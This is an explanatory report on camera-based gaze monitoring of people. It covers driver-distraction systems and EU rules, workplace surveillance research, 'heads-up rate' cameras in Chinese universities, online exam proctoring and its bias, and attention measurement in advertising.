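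A driver-monitoring camera sits on the dashboard, steering column or windscreen, and usually has an infrared lamp so that it works at night. For each frame, the software estimates where the head and eyes point and assigns the result to a region, such as the road, a mirror, the instruments or the driver's lap. An error of ten degrees rarely makes the software confuse the road with a phone in the lap, but it is much more likely to make it confuse a wing mirror with the window next to it.

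The simplest system then runs a timer, and European law sets its limits. Under the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, new models of car, van, truck and bus have needed a distraction warning since July 2024, and all newly sold vehicles since July 2026. Under detailed rules the European Commission adopted in 2023, the system must start working at 20 kilometres an hour. It must warn a driver who keeps looking at an area low in the cabin, roughly where a phone in the lap would be, for six seconds, or for 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour or more. A truck travelling at 80 kilometres an hour covers about 78 metres in 3.5 seconds.

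A timer like this misses a driver who looks up briefly between glances at her phone. The AttenD algorithm, which Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström developed at Sweden's road research institute, instead keeps a store of two seconds that drains while the driver looks away and refills, after a delay of a tenth of a second, when she looks back at the road. If she looks at her phone for 1.5 seconds, at the road for 0.6 seconds and at the phone again, the store falls to 0.5, rises to 1.0 and runs out after one more second. The alarm then sounds, although no single glance came near 3.5 seconds. AttenD gives the driver an extra second for mirrors and the speedometer before the store begins to drain, so that careful driving doesn't count as inattention. Euro NCAP, the body that rates new cars for safety, rewards systems that similarly add up short glances and warn the driver after she has looked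 away for a total of ten seconds within half a minute.

Under the General Safety Regulation, the warning system also may not record continuously or keep more data than it needs to work. It must process the data in a closed loop, delete them immediately afterwards and never make them available to third parties. According to the preamble, such systems should work without biometric information, including facial recognition. A haulage company therefore can't use the built-in system to find out how often a driver looked down last month, because the data have been deleted. But the regulation does not stop the company from fitting a second camera that keeps such a record. Data-protection law and the AI Act govern that camera, and the AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions does not extend to detecting fatigue.

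### When the alert reaches a manager

In 2021 Amazon began installing Netradyne cameras in the vans that deliver its parcels in the United States. One of the four lenses faces the driver. When the system detects distraction, among other things, it plays a spoken warning in the cab and uploads video of the event. These events count towards a weekly scorecard that can affect drivers' bonuses and the income of the small companies that employ them. Drivers told the magazine Vice in 2021 that the cameras had penalised them for looking at a side mirror, adjusting the radio or being cut off by another car. Amazon said that accidents had fallen by 48 per cent in a 2020 trial. That figure is hard to assess without the number of accidents, and other things may have changed during the trial, which ran through the first year of the pandemic.

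One union told GAO that some employers monitor whether truck drivers' eyes face forward and may use the data to discipline them.

A false alarm has different consequences when it goes to a manager than when it stays in the cab. Suppose a driver checks her mirrors 1,000 times in a shift, and the software mistakes one such glance in 500 for distraction. If the alerts stay in the cab, she hears two needless beeps a day. She knows immediately that they are wrong and can ignore them, though after enough of them she may ignore correct alerts too. If each alert goes to a manager, she has ten events against her name after five shifts. A colleague whose face the software reads better, with one mistake in 2,000, has two or three. The first driver seems to be distracted four times as often, and the manager would have to watch the videos to learn that both drove equally well.

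Trials suggest that a manager's involvement changes drivers' behaviour most. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) compared working drivers who got warning lights in the cab, drivers who got the lights and coaching from a supervisor with video of their driving, and drivers who got neither. Risky driving fell significantly more with lights and coaching than with neither, but the lights alone made no significant difference. In an earlier study by Hickman and Hanowski (2011), two truck companies used lights and coaching together for 13 weeks, and the rate of risky events fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other. The recorders in these studies reacted to manoeuvres such as hard braking and swerving, so neither study tested gaze monitoring.

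The evidence on cameras that track the eyes is thinner. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback*, studied commercial drivers in Australia with a camera that detected signs of falling asleep. Drivers had 66 per cent fewer fatigue events when the system gave alerts in the cab than when it recorded silently, and 95 per cent fewer when the alerts also reached the employer. One of the researchers worked for the camera's manufacturer. Ahlström, Kircher and Kircher (2013) tested AttenD's gaze warnings on seven drivers, who covered an average of more than 4,000 kilometres each. With the warnings on, the drivers looked at the rear-view mirror more and at the dashboard less.

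All of these studies counted risky events or glances, because crashes are too rare to count in trials of this size. Fewer risky events probably mean fewer crashes, but not necessarily. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2020 study of truck drivers whose hours, not eyes, were tracked electronically. The monitored drivers were less likely to exceed the legal limit on driving time but more likely to crash, and they may have been driving faster to finish before their time ran out.

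Given these results, a compromise might keep most of the benefit of gaze monitoring. The software could warn the driver in the cab and send a clip to a supervisor only when it detects something serious or repeated. A rule would require supervisors to use the clip for coaching and let the driver see it and respond. An automatic score removes the coaching conversation, which seems to produce the benefit, while keeping the part of the process that drivers resent.

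### What monitoring in general does to workers

Researchers have studied the electronic monitoring of workers since the 1980s, mostly in call centres. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. To show their size, the last two columns convert each correlation into the share of workers who would fall in the upper half for that outcome, if half of them were monitored and the results followed a bell curve.

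| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Monitored workers in the upper half | Unmonitored workers in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 46% | 54% |
| Stress | 0.11 | 54% | 46% |
| Performance | −0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting resources | 0.09 | 54% | 46% |

The harm is small on average, but even a small harm needs a benefit to justify it, and monitoring does not improve performance. Siegel and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that it would. They also found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen the effects on satisfaction and stress. Laboratory studies, some of which ask students to do a dull task for a few minutes, probably understate the effects on people who are monitored for years.

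A separate meta-analysis, whose 2022 version covered more than 23,000 people, also found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and found more stress whatever form the monitoring took, Scientific American reports. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. Using a camera to track a worker's eyes in her own home is one of the more invasive forms of monitoring.

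Monitoring can work in some cases even if its average effect is zero. In a 2024 study of remote freelancers on the website Upwork, the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20 per cent when they were allowed to switch off monitoring without being told why, but it didn't fall when they were told they had earned this freedom through good work. The researchers concluded that an employer might do better to spend the money on good managers.

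Surveys find that monitoring is common, but they define it so differently that their percentages are a poor guide to camera use. In a 2026 poll of 4,000 remote workers in Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, commissioned by a remote-first company, 46.1 per cent said that their employer monitored them in some way, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Workplace monitoring research*. The method they reported most often was regular check-ins or status meetings, which few people would call surveillance. The most closely monitored workers were also the most likely to work while ill. Monitoring may cause this, or employers who monitor closely may also disapprove of sick leave.

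In a working paper for the European Commission, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) studied software that manages workers. They found that it was most strongly linked to lost discretion and more intense work where it directs tasks and sets the pace, and the effects seemed to add up when employers combined several such practices. The links differed considerably between countries, so the same software may do more harm where workers have less say in its use.

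Almost none of the research on worker monitoring concerns gaze. The nearest evidence on cameras comes from *Monitoring what and how* (Jeske and Santuzzi, 2015), a survey of 190 student workers that found lower job satisfaction and commitment under close monitoring. It grouped cameras with records of typing, chats and phone calls. Gaze monitoring could be worse for workers than the average form of monitoring, because people can't stop moving their eyes the way they can stop visiting a website. It could also be better if it is used only in vehicle cabs and prevents crashes. Nobody has yet measured its effects on office workers well enough to know.

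### The employers' case and the unions' case

Employers' best argument for monitoring home workers is security. Sutherland presents the webcam as a replacement for an office's locked doors, guards and colleagues who would notice someone photographing a screen, and says its clients would not trust people to work at home without it. The argument is strong for workers who handle card numbers all day. But a person can photograph a screen in five seconds, and a webcam that takes one picture every three minutes would miss this about 35 times out of 36, though it may still deter people. Sutherland also sells a feature that hides sensitive data on the screen, which protects the data without photographing anyone. Security does not justify measuring gaze either, since detecting phones and strangers would be enough.

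Safety is a stronger argument for monitoring, particularly for drivers. GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025) reviewed 122 studies of monitoring, of which 13 found that it can reduce the risk of injury and four found that it increased the risk. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, complained that GAO's earlier summary of public comments had obscured such benefits with alarming language. The complaint is fair for safety tools, but problems arise when employers use them for other purposes. Representatives of trade associations, who speak for employers, told GAO that most monitoring tools were designed for safety and security and could do a poor job of measuring productivity.

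Employers also argue that monitoring is fairer than managers' impressions, especially of remote workers they rarely see. That may be true of counting resolved complaints or finished reports, but gaze is a less direct measure of work. People whom GAO interviewed warned that monitoring software misses reading, thinking and helping colleagues away from the screen. A gaze monitor would also count these activities as inattention. Employers can check whether gaze predicts output only if they can measure output, and then they don't need the gaze data.

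Unions' main concern is stress. Employers can reply that the average effect is small and that being open about monitoring reduces the damage to morale. Ravid's finding supports the point about openness, but stress rose in his data even under milder monitoring. The average also doesn't show how much a small rise in stress may matter to someone like the New Jersey worker with lupus.

The usual reply to concerns about false flags is that a person reviews them, and Sutherland says so explicitly. Review helps only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the software, and three of the 11 organisations that GAO interviewed said some employers believe monitoring tools don't make mistakes. Eight said employers could misuse the data to make decisions about people without any human review. The New Jersey branch of the union federation AFL-CIO has made this issue central to its campaign for a state law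 on AI at work. *Not Fired by a Robot* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the branch's president accepts that AI can make work safer, but argues that developers now collect the rewards while workers bear the risk when an algorithm is wrong.

Loss of autonomy is a harder objection for employers to answer, because control is often the purpose of monitoring. A worker who must click "break mode" and give a reason before going to the toilet has lost some autonomy even if the software never makes an error. Software monitoring is also more constant than the human supervision employers can cite as precedent, because a supervisor looks up only now and then and forgets most of what she sees.

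Unions also worry about the records that cameras leave. An employer may introduce a system for safety or security and later use its data to justify a dismissal, or the data may leave the company. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports that an investigation by three American universities found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. Employers reply that they need records to investigate breaches and defend themselves in disputes. Workers sometimes need them too, for example to prove that another car cut them off. Keeping the clips that someone has challenged and deleting everything else within days would meet both needs. Sutherland lets organisations that use its Sentinel AI decide how long to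 keep the data.

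## How is gaze monitoring used in classrooms and online exams?

Schools and universities monitor gaze mainly in lecture halls and online exams. In lecture halls, wall cameras measure what percentage of students have their heads up. Most universities that collect this figure use it only as background information on teaching, but a few include it in lecturers' appraisals. In online exams, software monitors a student through her own webcam and marks the moments when she looks away, and she can lose a grade as a result.

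### Nanjing University and the heads-up rate

In the summer of 2026, Nanjing University refitted 113 shared classrooms on its Xianlin campus for about 31.5 million yuan, or about 280,000 yuan a room. The tender included face detection, face recognition, automatic headcounts and a "heads-up rate", the share of students whose heads are up, according to Wang Xuanhui's (2026) report for the Shanghai news site The Paper, *Nanjing University Responds to the "Smart Classroom" Controversy*. The cost also covered new sound and video equipment, live links between campuses and lecture recordings.

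In early November the university told students it would use the system to record attendance in some courses for a week. A screenshot then spread online. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) describes three camera views of a partly filled lecture hall with a row of numbers underneath: 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late, an attendance rate of 59.75 per cent and a heads-up rate of 92.63 per cent.

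That heads-up rate corresponds to 88 of the 95 students present, but many of them had computers on their desks, and someone watching a film on a laptop may well have her head up. The rate also leaves out absent students, so it rises when bored students skip the lecture. The same 88 students are only 55 per cent of the 159 on the list. The count of 70 latecomers is odd too. Added to the 95 students present, it exceeds 159, so either most of those present had arrived late or the software miscounted.

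Some students told reporters that the university had not asked for their consent, and they worried that it and its technology suppliers might obtain their face data. They also disliked having their raised heads counted, even without face recognition. A lecturer angered students further by telling a class group chat that attendance would directly affect coursework marks and that the university might even cancel exam results. Chen Lei, Lu Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the University "Heads-Up Rate" Controversy*, interviewed a Nanjing student whose lecturer had warned that the university would check attendance by camera. The next day, a class that usually had low attendance was full, although the student didn't know whether anyone would really check.

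In a statement on 4 November, Nanjing University (2026) denied that attendance would count towards grades. It said the attendance trial was part of a routine mid-term inspection and would provide data for improving courses. It also said that, without authorisation, the system does not collect faces or other biometric data in teaching or perform face recognition. The university said it had stopped calculating the heads-up rate because students now learn in more varied ways in class, and that the leaked picture was someone's personal screenshot from an online inspection at its Suzhou campus in May.

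Software can count 95 people without identifying any of them, but the university has to identify an absent student to deduct her marks. That requires face recognition, a roll call or a person checking the video. If the system only counts, it couldn't have carried out the lecturer's threat by itself.

Other parts of the statement are less reassuring. Jimu News' *Nanjing University's Smart Classrooms Cause Controversy* (2026), a commentary, asks how the university reconciles its denial with a tender that required face recognition, and whether "no longer" means that it used to count raised heads. The screenshot suggests that it did, since it shows a heads-up rate and the university dates it to May. The university also did not explain who could give the "authorisation" that would allow face recognition.

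### What other universities count, and what they claim

In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, attracted worldwide attention with cameras that scanned pupils every 30 seconds and classified their facial expressions and behaviour, such as reading, writing or slumping on the desk. Chen and colleagues report that China Pharmaceutical University installed face recognition in some classrooms in 2019 to register students and to spot lowered heads, phones and dozing. Researchers are still building systems that try to read students' feelings. *Multidimensional Evaluation of Classroom Teaching Based on Computer Vision* (Lin and Chen, 2025) describes one that uses classroom cameras to report students' behaviour, emotional state and attendance.

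China Newsweek's *Students Only Look Up When the Talk Turns to Friendship and Dating* (2026) reports that many universities now routinely calculate "three rates", for attendance, raised heads and occupied front rows. Some add a fourth for interaction. The table gives examples from China Newsweek, Chen and colleagues, and Peking University's *Sun Yat-sen University's AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System*.

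| University | What it measures | What it does with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang University | Teaching quality, using 323 recording classrooms | Monitors courses |
| Jiangnan University | Raised heads, interaction, front rows | Calls in lecturers with low rates, which may affect their appraisals, according to a student |
| Southern Medical University | Headcount, raised heads | Adjusts lecturers' teaching scores, according to a student |
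| Sun Yat-sen University | Images, speech and text from lessons | Gives feedback to teachers and administrators |
| Wuhan University, School of Urban Design | Attendance, raised heads | Makes them 30 per cent of a course's quality rating |
| A leading university in Shaanxi, not named | The three rates | Studies teaching, with no effect on promotion or grades |

The heads-up rate doesn't depend on cameras. China Newsweek lists Wuhan's rule, the harshest in the table, among examples of inspection by people. Under this rule, a lecturer whose rating is among the university's ten lowest twice in a row may not lead a course the following term. At a university in Henan, inspectors tour the classrooms and the economics school posts low heads-up rates in a staff chat group. This has no formal consequences, but an economics lecturer there said it humiliates people.

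Reports differ on how often universities attach consequences to camera data. Mao Li (2026), in *Smart Classrooms Should Put Their "Smartness" to Proper Use*, writes that some link these rates directly to students' grades and lecturers' performance. Guangming Daily's *What Yardstick Do University Classes Need?* (2026) quotes education researcher Li Mingliang as saying that the few universities trying to link the data to coursework marks or staff appraisals have not yet put this into practice. Another researcher, Gao Ming, says a few already include the rates in appraisals. Xu Gaoming, an education professor, says most use the data only as a reference and don't tie them directly to lecturers' performance reviews or promotion. A link to lecturers' careers is therefore fairly well documented at a few universities, but a link to students' grades remains unproven. Guangming Daily's interviewees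 agree that installation has outpaced regulation. Many universities have bought a system without deciding who may use the data or for what.

He Tao (2026) reports in *Why Should Universities Need Surveillance to Make Students Look Up?* that one university claims its system raised attendance by 16 per cent and students' attention by 14 per cent. The attendance figure is plausible, since a Nanjing student saw a classroom fill up overnight. But attendance may fall again once students learn that nothing happens to those who stay away. Dai reported in *Chinese university uses AI to check class attendance rates* that a Hangzhou university using such checks also reported higher attendance, but only for the first two weeks. The attention figure is much weaker evidence. If the university measured attention by raised heads, students could produce the whole increase by looking up.

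Asking students directly doesn't solve this problem. In *Application of artificial intelligence to measure attention levels in university students*, Edquén Barboza, Flores Ramirez and colleagues studied an attention monitor with 160 students at a Peruvian university. They measured how lively the students found the class and how attentive they judged themselves to be. People may rate themselves differently just because they know a camera is checking their attention.

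### Feedback on teaching, or a score for posture

The strongest reason for putting cameras in lecture halls is that many lecturers can't manage attendance on their own. A philosophy lecturer whom China Newsweek calls Liu Han teaches classes of 50 to 100. In October an inspector found ten students missing from one class, but the sign-in app showed only three absences, so at least seven students had signed in without being there. The inspector asked why Liu hadn't checked the numbers himself. Inspectors recommend three roll calls per class, which would take up teaching time. An automatic headcount would have found the gap in seconds without recording where anyone looked.

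Distraction in class is also a real problem. Liu has seen doctoral students at elite universities playing games on tablets in class, and says students keep playing even when he walks over to them. Lecturers may be reluctant to intervene because students rate their teaching at the end of term. His university's system can detect someone holding a phone sideways to play a game, but a teacher still has to go and check.

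He Tao accepts using cameras to assess whole classes and help teachers improve, but not to assess individual students. Liu Hong (2026), in *What Can the "Heads-Up Rate" in University Classes Tell Us?*, instead distinguishes between using a number to find something worth investigating and using it as a verdict. If most students look down 40 minutes into every lecture, the lecturer may want to know, and she can recall that she sets a written problem at that point. An administrator comparing percentages across a faculty wouldn't know that.

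This distinction seems right, and class averages are also more reliable than judgements about one student. But the lecturer would need to keep the figures to herself. Once an administrator can rank her against colleagues, she has a reason to raise the number by other means.

Chen and colleagues describe Han Yanyan, a lecturer in southern China who found extra cameras in her classroom on the first day of term. Nobody had told her whether the system was running. She had planned to discuss student social life and AI-written homework, and to use examples from the short online dramas her students watch, which she expected would make them look up. Instead she kept to the textbook, afraid that the software would classify improvisation as straying from the subject. She also began interrupting herself to tell students to raise their heads and look at her, although she didn't believe that head position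 measured attention, since a student looking down might be taking notes. Her fear faded when no colleague was punished, but the cameras had already made her lessons duller.

Students also adapt to being monitored. Ma Xiaolong (2026) recalls in *Why the Public Is So Sensitive About the "Heads-Up Rate"* that in 2025 the magazine Southern People Weekly found that staff at some universities told students to keep their heads up because cameras were filming. Gao Ming told Guangming Daily that students also pose when they think the camera is on them. When students perform attention in these ways, the rate mostly measures how well they respond to surveillance. The university is also likely to mistake the result for better teaching, so performed attention does more harm than an ordinary measurement error.

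The measurements are unreliable. Guangming Daily cites one university's test in which the heads-up rate was wrong about 12 per cent of the time, mostly because the software mistook note-taking for inattention. If the system in the Nanjing screenshot were equally inaccurate, it would misjudge about 11 of the 95 students, more than the seven it showed with their heads down. The newspaper also repeats another article's claim that a review of 104 studies from 2000 to 2022 put average false detections in real classrooms as high as 41.5 per cent. This figure is less useful because it is third-hand, mixes different tasks and includes software from long before modern image recognition. Xu Gaoming worries more about false precision, arguing that a precise but wrong figure is more dangerous than a rough guide.

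Many staff and students also object that nobody consulted them. Han and her colleagues worked out which two rooms had the new system by counting cameras. Lin Ping, a lecturer in Anhui, learned of her university's system only after its installation. At first, anyone who logged in could see every lecturer's data, and the university restricted access only after complaints. Consulting lecturers beforehand would probably have caught this problem at little cost. Beijing Youth Daily's *Smart Classrooms Must Not Become Surveillance Tools* (2026) supports smart classrooms in general but criticises the lack of clear rules on who collects such data, who may use them and how long universities keep them.

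### How looking away becomes a flag in an online exam

Remote proctoring means using a webcam to supervise an exam taken elsewhere. It grew quickly in 2020, when the pandemic closed exam halls. The EU's AI Act is more lenient about tracking exam candidates' gaze than about scoring students' attention. But the stakes for an individual are higher in an exam, because the software has the candidate's name.

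In a proctored online exam, the student typically starts by installing a program or browser extension and showing her identity card to the webcam. She may also have to film her room, which a US federal judge found unconstitutional in a 2022 case against a public university. The software then records her face, voice and screen. Some services have a person watch several candidates live, others have software flag suspicious events for someone to review afterwards, and many do both.

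The software typically flags off-screen gaze with a timer like the ones described earlier, based on the direction of the head and sometimes the eyes. When a student looks away for too long, the software records a time-stamped event. It combines these events with others, such as a second voice, a missing face or a switch to another window, into an overall rating. The American company Proctorio calls this rating a suspicion level, while its competitor Respondus gives each recording a review priority of low, medium or high.

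Instructors can often choose which behaviours count, but vendors seldom publish how far or how long a student must look away to be flagged, or how much each event adds to the total. A student therefore can't know whether a glance at the clock will count against her, and an instructor who accuses her of cheating may not know exactly what the software measured.

Some products also compare a student with her classmates. Unlike a fixed limit, this lets the software treat looking down often as normal when an exam allows scrap paper. But some students will stand out even if nobody cheats. Suppose 300 honest students take an exam, and the software flags those who look away for longer than the average by more than two standard deviations (a measure of spread). If their times follow a bell curve, it will flag about seven of them. Conversely, if half the class copies from notes, looking down will seem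 normal.

Vendors stress that a person, not their software, decides who cheated. This safeguard depends on someone reviewing the sessions that the software flags. In 2021 the proctoring company ProctorU stopped selling software-only services after finding that institutions reviewed only about 11 per cent of flagged sessions.

Even a careful reviewer often can't tell from a recording whether a student cheated. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a 17-year-old at a Florida college received a zero on a biology exam after the company Honorlock flagged her. Her professor had watched the recording and wrote that she often looked down and away from the screen before answering. She denied cheating. The video could show that she looked down but not what she was looking at, so the professor's review left the same ambiguity as the software's flag. The review probably carried more weight with the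 college than the flag alone would have.

### Do the flags catch people who cheat?

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), by Laura Bergmans and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, reports the best-known independent test. Thirty computer science students took a test under Proctorio. The researchers asked six of them to cheat in various ways and five others to act nervously while answering honestly. The software flagged none of the six cheaters. A person who independently checked the recordings caught one.

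Six cheats are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. A detector that normally caught four cheats in ten would still miss all six about one time in 20, so Proctorio could be weak rather than useless. Computer science students are probably also better than most at evading software. However, the result does rule out a system that would catch nearly everyone. Most of the students believed that Proctorio made cheating harder, and the researchers compared it to a placebo, which works because people believe in it.

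Deterrence is a reasonable argument for proctoring, and some evidence supports it. Dendir and Maxwell, in *Cheating in Online Courses* (2020), found that average scores fell in two online courses after the university introduced webcam recording. This is what one would expect if some students had been cheating before, though nerves could also explain part of the fall. But deterrence requires only that students think someone may be watching, so a camera that never measured gaze would deter them about as well.

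Researchers have reported much better detection with their own systems. In *Automated Online Exam Proctoring* (2017), Atoum, Chen and colleagues combined gaze estimation with speech, text and phone detection, using a webcam, a microphone and a second camera worn on the head. They recorded 24 people, who cheated in various ways for the study. The system detected about 87 per cent of cheating segments and wrongly flagged two per cent of honest ones. At that rate, if an exam had 100 such segments and the errors were independent, 87 per cent of honest students would be flagged at least once. Few students would agree to wear a head camera for an ordinary test.

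Later work has improved the models more than the tests used to evaluate them. In 2024, Liu, Ren and colleagues presented a method that analyses gaze angle, head position, facial features, posture and the background together. On the same recordings of 24 people, it scored 87.6 on the ranking scale from the earlier section, where 50 is guessing. That score may not carry over to real exams, because people who cheat at a researcher's request may move differently from students who are afraid of being caught.

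In *Watching the Watchers* (2022), security researchers Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues took apart four programs that American law schools and state bars use for exams. They found that users could easily bypass all of the anti-cheating measures. The gaze check is just as easy to avoid. A student can listen to answers through an earpiece, or place notes at the edge of the screen, where a typical webcam error of several degrees makes a glance at them hard to distinguish from looking at the exam. He Tao points out that a student in a lecture could face the front while reading something on smart glasses, and the same trick would work in an exam.

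Few independent trials have tested commercial products on students known to be cheating, so the small experiment by Bergmans and colleagues still gets more weight than it should. Vendors have updated their software since 2021 and may have improved it. They could show any improvement cheaply by letting outsiders repeat the experiment with a few hundred students.

A university could also ask how much it loses without proctoring. Chan and Ahn, in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (2023), compared the scores of 2,010 students in 18 courses at an American university before and after the pandemic moved their exams online without supervision. Students who did well in the supervised exams generally did well in the unsupervised ones, with an average correlation of 0.59. But the exams took place in 2020, before students could paste a question into a chatbot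 and get a good answer. The case for supervision is stronger now, but it supports exam halls at least as much as webcams.

### Who gets flagged

In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues compared how often Respondus Monitor flagged recordings of 357 undergraduates at an American university for an instructor to review, by the students' race, skin tone and sex. The software flagged Black students and students with darker skin significantly more often. Women with the darkest skin were far more likely to be flagged than darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex.

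Unequal flagging does not by itself prove that the extra flags were wrong, because nobody knew for certain who had cheated. But a technical explanation is more plausible than a difference in honesty. When software can't find a face, it may report that the student has left her seat or that something is blocking the camera. In 2021 Lucy Satheesan, a student, found that Proctorio appeared to use free face-detection models from the OpenCV software library. When she ran these models on a large collection of portraits, they missed 57 per cent of the Black faces and 40 per cent of the white ones. Both rates are high, but the gap between them would produce more false alarms for Black students.

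Gaze estimation can widen the gap, since most of the models that Akgül and colleagues tested made larger errors for Black people. But Yoder-Himes and colleagues measured the software's overall rating, so their results can't show how much of the disparity came from gaze.

A later Dutch case shows how hard it is to prove bias in an individual exam. Robin Pocornie, a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, said that Proctorio could not detect her face unless she shone a lamp on it, which she attributed to her dark skin. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, which left the university to disprove it. The university produced log data from her exams, and in 2023 the institute concluded that the software had not disadvantaged her, but it faulted the university for handling her complaint carelessly. Students can't normally obtain such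 logs, so the shift in the burden of proof mattered even though she lost on the main point.

An institution can check for this bias without knowing who cheated. It can compare flag rates between groups, then have reviewers who haven't seen the flags judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged recordings. If reviewers clear 95 per cent of the flags on dark-skinned women but 70 per cent of those on white men, the software is wrong more often when it flags the women. Flagging everyone would also equalise the rates, but it would waste the reviewers' time. Something close to this happened in California's online bar exam in October 2020, when software flagged about a third of nearly 9,000 candidates. Bar officials cleared most of them, but only after the candidates had spent weeks fearing for their careers.

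### Students who look away for other reasons

Many students look away from the screen because of the way they see, think or move. Some people with damage to the centre of the retina look slightly to one side of a word to read it with a healthier part, so even a perfect measurement of their gaze will not match the word they are reading. A blind student using a screen reader has no reason to face the screen. Students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may look around the room often, and those with Tourette syndrome may have tics that turn the head or eyes. The eye conditions discussed earlier, such as nystagmus, also cause measurement errors.

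A nervous student may fidget and look around, and she is likely to become more nervous if she knows the software may treat this as suspicious. Woldeab and Brothen, in *21st Century Assessment* (2019), compared students who took exams in a test centre with students proctored online. Students prone to test anxiety scored lower in general, especially those proctored online. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the webcam may not explain the whole difference.

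Looking away out of habit affects the most people and gets the least protection. A student who thinks better when she looks away, like the children Phelps and colleagues trained, may look at the ceiling before each difficult answer. Like the Florida professor, a reviewer would then see her look away, pause and write the correct answer, which is also what someone reading notes would be expected to do.

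Universities can make several accommodations. An instructor can switch off the eye and head movement checks for one student or for everyone, if the product allows it. The disability office can tell reviewers in advance that a student looks to one side, uses a magnifier or needs to leave the room. A student can also sit the exam with a human invigilator, who can check the desk for notes. If that isn't possible, the university can replace the exam with an oral test or an assignment.

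The individual arrangements usually require a diagnosis and a request before the exam. This excludes students who don't know they have a condition, can't afford an assessment or would rather not tell their university, as well as students who have no condition but look at the ceiling while they think. Switching off the gaze check for one student leaves the other checks running, so a tic that hides her face could still produce a flag.

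Switching off gaze flags for the whole class protects all of these students and, on current evidence, would probably reduce detection of cheating only slightly. Cheats could look at notes without setting off an alert, but an instructor with other grounds for suspicion, such as two identical answers, could still watch the recording. Universities can also set exams that allow notes, so that looking down breaks no rule. Such exams don't stop a candidate from getting help from another person or a chatbot, and a university that needs to prevent that would do better to hold the exam in person.

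## How is gaze measured in shops, streets and advertising?

People walking past an advertising screen often don't know that a camera is on them. The company that runs the screen wants to tell advertisers how many people looked, for how long, and roughly how old they were, and it doesn't need names for that. Most of these systems count faces turned towards the screen and don't estimate where the eyes point. Advertisers get closer to measuring gaze itself by recruiting people to watch adverts in front of their own webcams.

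### How a sign counts looks

A small camera in or above the screen films whoever passes. Software detects the faces, and this step already excludes many people who are not looking at the screen, because a detector trained on frontal faces tends to miss people facing elsewhere. The software gives each face a temporary number to follow it from frame to frame, and may also estimate which way the head points. If the face stays turned towards the screen for long enough, perhaps a second, the system counts a view. Many products then estimate the person's age and sex. The operator receives totals, for example 1,200 passers-by and 300 views between eight and nine o'clock, with an average viewing time of two seconds.

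Head direction only roughly shows where a person is looking. A sign 1.2 metres wide takes up about 17 degrees of the view of someone standing four metres away. If the software counts anyone whose head points within 30 degrees of the sign, it will also count a person looking at a shop window two metres to the side. It may miss someone who glances at the sign without turning her head.

The minimum time a person must face a sign to count as a viewer matters just as much. Suppose six people face a sign for 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 and 4 seconds. The sign has four viewers with a one-second minimum and two with a two-second minimum. An advertiser comparing signs from two companies needs to know which minimum each company uses.

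Counting how many different people looked is harder than counting looks. If a shopper leaves the camera's view and comes back, the system gives her a new temporary number and counts her twice. To recognise her, the software has to keep some description of her face, so a more accurate headcount requires data that could also identify people.

Cameras on shop shelves need finer precision, since the shop wants to know which product a customer looked at. At one metre, a ten-degree error shifts the estimated gaze point by about 18 centimetres, more than the width of most packets. A shelf camera can therefore more easily show which section of the shelf a customer faced than which brand they considered. *Audience measurement using a top-view camera and oriented trajectories* (2019) proposes an overhead depth camera, which measures distances. The method uses head position to estimate which part of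 a large display a person is facing. One such camera can cover several displays, and it avoids the privacy problems of filming faces.

| Method | What "attention" means | Whom it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on a sign | A face turned towards the screen for long enough | Everyone who passes |
| Overhead depth camera | A head facing part of a display | Everyone in the area, without a view of their faces |
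| Webcam panel | An estimated gaze point on the screen | People who agreed to take part |
| Prediction model for web adverts | The gaze a panel would probably have given the advert | Everyone who loads the page, without a camera |

### Watching people watch adverts

Market researchers test adverts on people they recruit online. *Monitoring Viewer Attention During Online Ads* (Bishay, Page and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Participants agree to let the company record their faces. They then watch the advert on a computer or phone, at home or at work, and answer survey questions. Panel companies usually give them a small payment or points they can exchange for vouchers. Software analyses their facial expressions to estimate whether they liked the advert and might buy the product. Bishay and colleagues work for Affectiva, which is owned by the eye-tracking firm Smart Eye. Affectiva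 has millions of such recordings from more than 100 countries.

Some participants talk to a colleague or watch television instead, and the company wants to find them and discard their reactions. This is difficult because nobody has calibrated the system, and the software doesn't know how big the screen is or where the webcam sits. Bishay and colleagues' method works these out from the recording. It first calculates where each gaze line meets the plane of the screen, much as in the laptop example earlier, and then shifts all the points together:

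corrected gaze point = estimated gaze point − average of all estimated gaze points

If the webcam is on a second monitor to the left, every estimate is off by about the same amount, and the subtraction removes the shift. A model trained on 158 recordings of people following a dot then corrects some of the remaining error. On a computer, the software estimates the screen's size from the person's distance to the camera, because people tend to sit farther from larger screens. On a phone, it estimates which way the person is holding the device from their average gaze, face position and head turn, and uses the majority result. When the picture is too poor to show the eyes clearly, it uses head direction alone.

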